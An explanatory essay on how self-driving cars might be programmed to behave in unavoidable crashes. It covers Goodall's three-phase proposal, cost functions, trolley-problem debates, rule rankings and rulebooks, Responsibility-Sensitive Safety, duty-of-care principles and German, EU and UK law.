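# Programming ethical crash behaviour into self-driving cars: rules, machine learning and natural language

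## Why a self-driving car needs a policy for crashes

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, without a human ready to take over at once. Many times a second, the software turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a picture of lanes, vehicles, people and debris, then predicts where everything that moves will probably be over the next few seconds. A component called the planner compares possible trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is a path through space together with the speed at each point. A controller turns the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. Some recent designs combine these steps in a single neural network, which still outputs a trajectory.

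Usually at least one trajectory avoids every collision, and the car's planner takes it. Occasionally there is none, and how the car brakes and steers in the last second or two then affects whom it hits, how hard, and with which part of the car. If the manufacturer writes no special code for this case, whatever the ordinary planner outputs is in effect its policy.

Noah Goodall, then a research scientist at a transport research centre in Virginia, asked what a self-driving car's crash policy should be in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). He knew of no earlier published research on how highly automated cars ought to crash. He argued that even perfect cars will crash, that some of their choices before a crash are moral, and that there is no obvious way to write human morals into software. Despite this difficulty, he proposed building the software in three phases.

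### Crashes that good driving does not prevent

At 100 km/h a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight, according to Goodall's companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014). The software can't predict with certainty what everyone nearby will do in that time, so it can't rule out a collision.

In 2004 the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined an inevitable collision state as one in which every trajectory open to the robot ends in a collision. As a safeguard, the robot would check each planned trajectory and reject it if it led into such a state, for example by driving at an obstacle with too little room left to brake. This works better among walls and parked cars than among human drivers, pedestrians and deer, because whether a collision is inevitable then depends on what they do next. Goodall recounts that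 researchers who applied the idea to public roads therefore used probabilities instead. Their software models how other road users are likely to behave and avoids states in which a collision is likely. A crash can still happen when someone behaves differently from the model.

More caution does not remove the problem, because evasive action is itself dangerous. In what traffic researchers call a flying pass, a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the sensor data look just like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that treated every flying pass as an emergency would take evasive action many times a day.

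In Goodall's clearest example of an unavoidable crash, a self-driving car is waiting at a red light, with queued vehicles on all sides, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car cannot avoid a collision. At best, it can move a little to soften the impact. The car made no earlier mistake, since it was right to stop at the light.

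Replacing human drivers would solve the problem only partly, and slowly. Goodall estimates that if every new vehicle sold in the United States were self-driving, it would still take 30 years to replace 90% of the fleet. Even a road reserved for flawless self-driving cars would have animals, pedestrians and cyclists on it, which were involved in roughly 256,000, 73,000 and 51,000 American crashes respectively in 2000. Humans were driving in those crashes, so the figures indicate the hazards but don't predict how many crashes would remain. Real self-driving cars also have hardware faults and software bugs, and can misperceive their surroundings.

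The car also cannot hand the decision to a passenger. Highway designers allow a driver 7 to 14 seconds to notice and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, but an emergency may leave only one or two. In a test-track study that Goodall cites, a quarter of the people riding in a partly automated car started reading, even though a researcher was sitting beside them.

### The bus on the bridge

The boxed-in car has almost nothing to choose between. Goodall's second example, which he adapts from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, leaves more room. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can:

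- turn left and go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle;
- hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles;
- try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, nobody crashes, but it has already drifted so far that this is unlikely. If it does not swing back, the two vehicles strike each other off-centre, and such a crash carries a greater risk of injury than the head-on one.

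To compare these, the planner needs a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number so that the planner can pick the lowest. Goodall offers what he calls a primitive form of one:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of outcomes that one trajectory could lead to, and $x$ is one outcome in that set. $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that trajectory, and $s(x)$ is its severity, meaning the harm a collision would do. Multiplying the two gives the risk of that outcome, and the sum is the total risk of the trajectory.

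Estimating $P$ is the most complex engineering task in the formula. It requires good sensors, crash physics, a model of what bus drivers do, and a measure of how reliable all three are. Better data can correct errors in $P$. The severity term puts death, injury and property damage on one scale, but no measurement can determine their relative weights. Goodall calls this term the most morally difficult part.

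Some invented numbers illustrate how much it matters. Harm runs from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead). The car has one occupant, who would suffer 0.9 in going off the bridge, 0.5 in the head-on crash and 0.8 in the off-centre one. The bus has a 90% chance of staying where it is and carries twenty passengers, each of whom would suffer 0.03, roughly a bruise, in either collision.

| Trajectory | Counting only the car's occupant | Counting the bus passengers too |
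|---|---|---|
| Off the bridge | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Head-on into the bus | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.9 × (0.80 + 0.60) = 1.26 |

The car hits the bus under the first count, but under the second it drives off the bridge and probably kills its occupant to spare twenty people a bruise each. The probabilities are the same in both columns. Most people would blame the adding up of harms, and I suspect they would be right, since many small harms should perhaps not count as much as a death. But that is an ethical view, and someone has to decide whether to write it into $s$. Goodall raises similar questions, such as what the car should do if the bus is empty and whether it matters if the passengers are children.

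A human driver on the bridge would have a moment to react, a narrow field of view and little experience of her car at the limits of its grip. Whatever she did, few people would judge it as a considered choice. Software can compare many trajectories quickly, and may find that braking while swerving works better than braking alone. But its response follows from logic that, in Goodall's words, was "defined by a programmer *ahead of time*", possibly years before the crash. The programmer was in no danger and had time to consult colleagues, lawyers and the public. It is therefore fair to ask the programmer, but not the driver, to justify the choice and say who agreed to it.

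A self-driving car's programming also affects more crashes than one driver's reflexes do, because every car in a fleet runs the same code. Even a slight bias towards protecting occupants would cause extra injuries to people outside the cars over the years. With machine learning, nobody writes the response to a particular crash, but people still choose the training data and the objective in advance.

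### Rules, outcomes and learning

Most of the terms used to discuss this choice come from two families of ethical theory. In deontological, or rule-based, ethics, whether an act is right depends on whether it respects certain duties and limits, while in consequentialist, or outcome-based, ethics it depends on the act's results. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, requires the act with the greatest total benefit, or the greatest expected benefit when the outcome is uncertain. Goodall's formula has a consequentialist form. A rule-based designer would instead start from hard constraints, such as never mounting a pavement, and consider only trajectories that meet them.

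Engineers like both rules and optimisation formulas because computers handle them well. Goodall thinks neither is enough alone, largely because computers take instructions literally. His example of a rule is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. Read literally, it would forbid a car to brake sharply before a collision, since braking can give the occupants whiplash. It might even prevent the car from leaving the driveway. Designers can add exceptions, but situations will keep arising on the road that no exception covers. A car that literally minimised harm would go wrong in a different way, for instance by aiming at a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

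Other fields combine ethical theories, and Goodall expects car designers to do the same. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is radiation protection, where any exposure must be justified, protection must be optimised, and no individual may exceed a dose limit. The dose limit is a rule that holds even when breaking it would reduce the total harm.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose work on moral machines Goodall relies on, distinguish two ways to build ethics into a machine. In a top-down design, people state the principles and programmers encode them. In a bottom-up design, the system learns moral behaviour from examples or rewards without anyone spelling it out. Wallach and Allen recommend combining the two.

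The case for the bottom-up approach rests on an analogy with translation. Experts spent years trying to write down the rules of languages for computers, but programs that later learned from text did much better. People may know ethics roughly as they know grammar, well enough to use it but not to write it out. The analogy is imperfect because imitating competent speakers produces good translations, but a car that imitates drivers may learn to push a neighbouring vehicle into oncoming traffic to save itself. Goodall wants the software to learn what people believe they ought to do, and their behaviour in real crashes is poor evidence of that.

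He also worries that nobody can easily work out a neural network's reasons by inspecting its internals. Buyers may well prefer a car that puts them first, which gives a manufacturer a motive to train its cars to do so. An outsider might discover this only by studying crash statistics over many years.

### Goodall's three phases

The three phases put these pieces in an order, each to begin when the technology allows.

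Phase 1 consists of agreed rules, which Goodall thought feasible with 2014 technology. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on the rules and publish them, partly to stop carmakers from building in too much self-protection. The rules would reflect principles that nearly everyone accepts: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users (people without a vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians and cyclists) deserve protection first. If the rules don't favour one option over another, for example because both lead to similar injuries, a numerical safety metric would decide. Goodall suggests basing this metric on the value-of-life estimates used in medicine, including those for choosing organ recipients, and keeping it independent of the insurance industry's standards. If the rules conflict or don't cover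 the situation, the car should brake and evade.

In Phase 2, engineers would train a neural network to handle the cases that the Phase 1 rules leave open, with those rules still in force as limits. The network would learn from simulated crashes and recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, for which people would score the possible actions as more or less ethical. Goodall hopes the scores would reflect judgement rather than reflex, because the scorers could take their time. He warns that a network trained on narrow data can learn morals that nobody intended.

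In Phase 3, the system must explain its decisions in natural language. After a crash, investigators need to know why the car acted as it did so they can repair the fault and prevent a repeat. The method Goodall had in mind, extracting readable rules from a trained network, was still a research topic when he wrote.

The bus example shows that phase 1 removes the worst options but leaves the contested ones. The rule about property does not help, because people may be hurt on all three trajectories. No pedestrian or cyclist is present. The preference for injury over death counts against leaving the bridge if that crash is likely to be fatal, but it does not clearly rank the other two trajectories, where death is a matter of probability. The choice therefore falls to the tie-breaking metric, or later to the network, and the difficulties with the severity term return. Goodall leaves fairly open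 how much the rules should cover. If there are only a few, the network decides nearly everything, while a large set would leave it little to learn.

Goodall, following Wallach and Allen, compares the arrangement to raising a child. Parents enforce limits long before the child can reason about them.

### Do such dilemmas ever happen?

The bridge case resembles the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A trolley's brakes have failed, and its driver can let it run on and kill five workmen or steer it onto another track and kill one. Many people in the industry think the comparison is a waste of time. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, formerly of the robotaxi company Waymo, says that journalists and philosophers discuss the problem but engineers do not. He says a self-driving car must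 never get into a trolley situation, because its designers built it to avoid one and never to react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions has a similar view.

This is surely right as a design goal, and careful driving will save more people than any crash policy. But it is wrong as a prediction that every accident will be avoidable, as the example of the truck driver at the traffic light shows, because other vehicles can hit a car however well it drives. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car struck him or her, according to the federal report that *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) summarises.

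When Goodall wrote, Google's test cars had covered some 435,000 miles under close human supervision. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to its own safety data, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Among the most common types of crash, front-to-rear collisions showed the smallest reduction, with 88 causing injuries compared with about 169 expected for human drivers. They make up roughly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published table does not show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

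These figures come from the company itself, and the human benchmark relies on adjustments, including one for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes an independent study with a smaller sample, which used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies do not publish their mileage. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency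 braking.

The crash record doesn't show how often a planner has had to choose between victims. A stationary car about to be hit from behind by a motorcycle usually has no such choice. The record therefore supports Goodall's claim that crashes continue, but does little to support or weaken his claim about dilemmas.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a better argument than Twohig's that dilemmas are rare. As Keeling (2019) summarises it in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can generally avoid the dilemma, while a car moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to carry out a choice. This seems broadly correct to me for hazards that a car drives into, but less convincing for the bus, which is itself moving. Even unlikely situations have to be considered in light of how far people drive.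 Americans alone drive about 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, from which Goodall infers that new situations requiring ethics will keep arising.

Himmelreich concludes that extreme situations are "a distraction" and that the hard questions arise in mundane ones, such as crosswalks, where a society has to balance competing interests. Goodall's view is closer to Himmelreich's than the bridge example suggests, and Keeling lists Goodall's later work among the challenges to trolley cases. Drivers make ethical decisions whenever they speed, or cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, because they shift risk from one person to another. A self-driving car does the same when it chooses how much space to leave between itself and a truck on one side and a small car on the other. The probability of harm is tiny each time, but the planner makes such choices constantly, so a small bias will eventually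 cause injuries.

On this view, the formula from the bridge example applies all the time, and $P$ becomes large in an emergency. Even a manufacturer that never expects its cars to meet the bus needs values for $s$ to decide how fast they should approach a crosswalk. I find this the most persuasive answer to the objection that such cases are unrealistic.

Keeling argues that trolley cases would be useful even if no car ever faced one. The ideal gas law assumes particles that have no size and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas meets these assumptions, but the law still describes real gases well enough to be useful. Trolley cases are also idealised, and philosophers use them to isolate which features of an act matter morally.

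Keeling's best illustration is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car nearby can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but saving the rest. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, and infers that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. Someone who shares that intuition has learned something about the cost function, even if the scene is improbable.

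Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected that real crashes involve risk, and that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies by separating the probabilities in the decision from the moral values. A car that is unsure whether a pedestrian will step out assigns a probability to each possibility, gives every outcome a moral value, and picks the action with the best weighted sum. Trolley cases bear only on the values, which need settling whether or not the outcome is certain. In Goodall's notation, they inform $s$ but do not affect $P$. The reply works, but Keeling grants that risk adds the further problem of how to weigh values across possibilities, and this weighing is most of what a planner does.

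Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, still describes the comparison with the trolley problem as controversial among philosophers. Others have continued to draw policies from it. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He holds this even assuming that one should divert Foot's trolley.

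Someone can accept that dilemmas exist and still object that, if self-driving cars save lives overall, ethical research that delays them will lead to more deaths. Goodall rated this as perhaps the strongest objection. In 2014 he could answer that the benefit was speculative, but that answer no longer holds, at least for Waymo. Another of his replies holds up better. The philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out that a fall in total deaths might still be unacceptable if one group was worse off, for example if fewer people died in cars but more died on bicycles. Waymo's figures show no such shift so far, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists. Checking for one requires counting the groups separately, and most operators do not publish the mileage needed to do this.

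## Fixed rules: constraints, rankings and traffic law

Before a planner can run Goodall's Phase 1 rules, such as the preference for injury over death, a programmer has to decide which sensor data trigger each rule, how to score a trajectory that breaks it, and which rule takes priority when rules conflict.

Even his default, "brake and evade", leaves many details unspecified. A car that brakes as hard as it can has little tyre grip left for swerving, so the programmer has to choose a balance between the two. She also has to specify what the car may swerve towards. Goodall's literal reading of Asimov's First Law shows the risk of leaving such details to common sense.

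The main ways to encode fixed rules are constraints combined with weighted costs, strict rankings, and partly ordered rulebooks. An everyday case shows the differences more clearly than a crash does. A parked car blocks most of the lane, crossing the solid centre line is illegal, and nothing is coming the other way. The example is adapted from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), with made-up distances. A 1 means the trajectory has the problem named at the top of the column.

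| Trajectory | Stuck behind the parked car | Crosses the solid line | Passes too close | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop and wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 m |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 m |
| C: cross the line, with just enough clearance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 m |
| D: cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 m |

### Constraints and weighted costs

Many planners use model predictive control. The software predicts where the car would go over the next few seconds under different sequences of steering and braking commands, chooses the sequence with the lowest penalty score, and carries out only its first step. It then repeats the calculation with new sensor data.

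Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this method already has a place for both families of ethical theory. Costs correspond to outcome-based ethics and constraints to rule-based ethics. Their basic cost function has nothing to do with ethics:

$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the gap between the predicted and desired paths at the $i$-th of $N$ future moments, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. A large $C_2$ makes the steering gentle, while a small one makes the car follow the desired path closely even if the wheel jerks.

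Gerdes and Thornton recommend making collision avoidance a hard constraint instead of adding a third term with a very large weight for hitting a pedestrian. The solver then discards every trajectory that hits someone, and smoothness matters only among the rest. With a weighted term, smooth steering could offset a collision, which no amount of smoothness should do. Also, when one term is a million times larger than another, the calculation becomes numerically unstable and the commands can jump about or become extreme.

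If the programmer also turns the solid line and the clearance into hard constraints, only trajectory A remains. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulation of a blocked lane, the car with hard lane boundaries stopped, could not continue, and became an obstacle to the traffic behind it.

The same approach fails in an unavoidable crash, because no trajectory meets the no-collision constraint. The problem then has no solution, and the solver returns no command. Every extra constraint makes this failure more likely. It can also happen without any moral dilemma, when a cyclist does something that the prediction model did not predict. Designers can build the constraints around the worst case, but according to *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025), this tends to make the car overly cautious.

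The usual repair is a slack variable, which lets the car break a constraint at a price. Suppose $y$ is the car's sideways position and $y_{\text{line}}$ is the position of the centre line. The hard constraint $y \le y_{\text{line}}$ becomes

$$y \le y_{\text{line}} + s,\qquad s \ge 0,$$

and the cost function gains a term $W s$. The variable $s$ measures how far over the line the car goes, and $W$ is the price per metre. With a high enough $W$, the solver crosses the line only if it has no permitted alternative, and then crosses as little as possible. Giving each constraint its own $W$ creates a hierarchy. Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid, in which the car follows rules until they conflict and then compares costs.

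With a lower $W$, the car may cross the line simply because waiting is worse. Suppose the penalties are 100 for being stuck, 20 for passing too close, 10 for crossing the line and 1 for each extra metre. The four trajectories then total 100, 21, 12 and 13, and the car picks C. If the penalty for crossing the line is 30 instead, the car squeezes past inside the lane. If the penalties for crossing and for passing too close are 150 each, it waits.

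Gerdes and Thornton vary the penalty for crossing the centre line by location. The penalty is low where the road allows passing but stays high where the car's view ahead is too short, and there the car may use the shoulder instead. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested such choices with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. She also drew on virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it expresses, to help set the weights. In the 2016 chapter's examples, a good taxi would give heavy weight to its passengers' comfort, and a good ambulance would leave more room around pedestrians.

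However, the numerical weights are hard to justify. A weight of 10 for a solid line means something only in relation to all the other weights, and changing any of them can change what the car does. Legislators could hardly debate whether that weight should be 10, although they could debate whether cars may cross a solid line to pass a parked car.

For collisions, Gerdes and Thornton propose three rules modelled on Asimov's:

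1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
3. Do not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or 2.

These rules refer to collisions, not injuries. A laser scanner can usually distinguish a pedestrian from a van, but it can't determine how badly a collision would hurt the pedestrian or the van's occupants. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules will sometimes produce the worse outcome, such as heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think society might tolerate this in return for clarity, since such crashes should be very rare.

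### Strict rankings

A strict ranking needs no weights between its levels. Mathematicians call it lexicographic because it works like the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first. The planner keeps only the trajectories that violate the top rule least. From those, it keeps the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on down the list. Hong Wang and colleagues proposed a controller based on this principle in 2020.

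For the parked car, suppose the order is "don't get stuck", "don't cross the line", "don't pass too close" and "keep the route short". The first rule eliminates A and the second eliminates C and D, so the car takes B. If the two middle rules change places, it takes C. The designer has to choose an order, but no longer needs to specify how many times worse one violation is than another. With the weights above, 100 extra metres of driving would carry the same penalty as being stuck, but under the ranking, being stuck is worse than any extra distance.

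This strictness causes trouble when two options are nearly equal on the top-ranked criterion. Suppose a ranking follows Goodall's preference for injury over death and puts the probability of a death first. If one trajectory has a 1.0% chance of killing someone and another a 1.1% chance, the car must take the first, even if it will certainly cripple three people and the second will cause no nonfatal injuries. Measured quantities almost never tie exactly, so a car would hardly ever use the lower levels of a ranking built directly on them.

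Designers can avoid this by specifying what counts as equal. Censi and colleagues score clearance as $\max(0,\,C_0 - l)$, where $l$ is the sideways distance to the parked car and $C_0$ is the distance required. Every trajectory with enough room scores zero, so C and D tie and the next rule can be used to choose between them. But somebody has to choose $C_0$. For a rule about deaths, the equivalent choice is how much extra risk of killing someone to ignore.

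### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks rules by priority but can leave some of them unranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the car supplier Aptiv. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed rule, for example, can multiply the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car keeps slowing down even when it is certain to hit someone. The system treats no outcome as infeasible, so the car can choose the least terrible one even when all of them are terrible.

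The rules have an order of priority, but the author may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if every rule on which $x$ does worse has a higher-priority rule on which $x$ does better:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(y) < r(x), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In the parked-car case, "don't get stuck" ranks highest and "keep the route short" ranks lowest. The line rule and the clearance rule are between them, with neither ranked above the other. Every other trajectory then beats A, and C beats D because it is shorter. B and C are not comparable because B is better on the line rule, C is better on the clearance rule, and no higher rule separates them.

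Censi and colleagues regard this gap as useful. A national regulator could publish a rulebook that sets only the priorities it cares about, and each manufacturer could set the rest. They tested both rankings of lane keeping and clearance on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The car planned a path inside its lane when lane keeping ranked higher, and planned to cross the boundary when clearance ranked higher.

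They also prove that three kinds of edit never reverse a preference already in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse earlier preferences. A rule that engineers write in response to a fatal crash will probably belong near the top, so they would have to recheck the car's behaviour in situations they thought they had settled.

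In 2019 nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. The company estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli were still working on how to optimise over such hierarchies in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and wrote that the hierarchies' exact structure remains unknown.

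### Rules that assign blame

All these encodings can also rank outcomes by who is at fault. The best-known set of rules of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS sets minimum distances between road users and prescribes how to respond when a gap becomes too small. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

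For one car following another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ and the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

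Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds. If the rear car is then assumed to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs a gap of about 40 metres. If the assumed minimum is 6 m/s², it needs 22 metres. Traffic law requires only a "reasonable and prudent" distance, so someone has to decide which assumption is reasonable.

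RSS is precise enough to allow formal proofs about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars obeying a formal version of RSS never collide along the direction of travel. The proof carries over to code derived from the model, but it can't guarantee that real cars match the model. For example, a patch of ice that cuts the available braking below $b_{\min}$ violates an assumption of the proof.

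RSS gives much less guidance once a crash is certain. It requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing if it can do so while keeping its distance from everyone else, so the car on the bridge must get out of the bus's way if it safely can. But if every trajectory ends in a collision, RSS assigns blame to the bus driver but doesn't specify which collision the car should choose. The roboticist Chris Gerdes makes this point in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He thinks it is fair for manufacturers to say they don't program trolley problems, but equally fair to ask what their cars would do in one.

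Censi and colleagues show what can happen if designers use blame to choose between unavoidable collisions. They fed the Renault's planner two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and its braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the planner gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way. By the figures given, the Renault would still have been moving at about 4 m/s on impact.

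So the planner accepted a faster impact to avoid being at fault. At these speeds the difference is small, but in a faster crash it could determine whether someone is injured or killed, and a planner that ranks fault above severity would still choose the faster impact. A respectable reason for that ranking is that people who drive properly should not suffer for others' mistakes. But the ranking also suits a manufacturer that wants to avoid lawsuits, and the code does not show which reason led to it.

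### The duty-of-care approach

In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton wanted firm rules for collisions but treated traffic law as something to weigh against other goals. They observed that human drivers speed a little and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked cars. Google's early self-driving cars got stuck at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely.

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. He worked with engineers at Ford, who wanted to know whether the company's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) concludes that it does. The law does not accept other drivers' speeding as a defence for speeding. If self-driving cars obey the traffic code, legislators can also change how the cars drive by changing the code, which works less reliably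 on people.

The approach requires the car, in order of priority, to maintain its duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. The duty of care is the ordinary legal requirement to act reasonably towards others on the road. In the United States, much of it comes from state traffic codes modelled on the Uniform Vehicle Code. The model code requires drivers to stay in their lane as nearly as practicable, keep a reasonable distance and drive at a reasonable speed. It also requires due care towards pedestrians regardless of its other provisions, and courts have extended a similar duty to other road users.

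Courts also recognise a defence of necessity. In *People v. Morris*, a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". D'Amato and colleagues conclude that breaking a traffic rule to prevent human harm can be lawful. If a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane and nothing is coming the other way, the car should cross the double yellow line.

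If a car is coming the other way, the self-driving car must not swerve into it. It should brake and steer as hard as it physically can within its own space, even if it hits the cyclist. The cyclist created the conflict by breaching a duty, and the oncoming driver did nothing wrong. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes says the car should resolve the conflict with the person who caused it, without involving anyone else. The car then never has to estimate who would suffer more, which he considers practically impossible.

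This answers the trolley problem, and an engineer can program it by turning the duties into margins around other road users, much like those in RSS. Gerdes argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that such a model would let developers interpret reasonableness somewhat differently from one another.

The approach works less well when nobody is at fault, as with the fallen trees, sinkholes and mechanical failures that Gerdes himself mentions. If the car's brakes fail on a hill and it must hit one of two pedestrians, it owes both the same duty and neither created the conflict. The approach also gives little guidance for a car stuck behind a parked car. Waiting harms no one, so necessity doesn't justify crossing the line. The words "as nearly as practicable" may justify it, but an engineer would again have to decide what they mean.

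### What the law requires

Germany addresses crash decisions most directly. In 2017 its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published twenty advisory rules. They include Goodall's preference for damaging property over injuring people. They forbid distinguishing between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, or weighing victims against one another. They also bar those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing uninvolved people. The commission nevertheless allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It's hard to see how a planner could do this in a particular crash without weighing some victims against others. The commission thought that true dilemmas, between one life and another, depend too much on the circumstances to standardise.

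Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made part of this binding law. The car's accident-avoidance system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If every alternative endangers human lives, it must not give further weight to personal characteristics. In programming terms, this is a short ranking plus a ban on certain inputs. The act doesn't specify whether saving five people takes priority over saving one.

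It does settle the case of the parked car. When a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, which usually means stopping safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who oversees the vehicle remotely and may approve the manoeuvre. A German self-driving car would therefore start with trajectory A and might take C once the supervisor had approved it.

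In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The group preferred not to prescribe answers to individual dilemmas, and wanted crash behaviour to follow from a fair distribution of risk in everyday driving. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which is binding, sets technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Like the German act, it bans weighting by personal characteristics. It also says the car must not prioritise its occupants' lives over those of people outside it. This rule addresses Goodall's worry that manufacturers would favour their own customers, although an inspector would still need a way to detect the bias.

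The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must also publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not rank victims. Its wording on infractions is closer to Gerdes and Thornton's costs than to a hard constraint, since it allows for some violations.

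### Who chooses the ranking

The best argument for written rules is that people can read them. Regulators and road users can object to a priority they dislike before a crash happens, and investigators can work out afterwards which rule decided the outcome. Goodall cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recommend decision trees over neural networks for this reason. The advantage is greatest for a short ranked list and considerably smaller when the list runs to 200 rules or its priorities depend on dozens of tuned weights.

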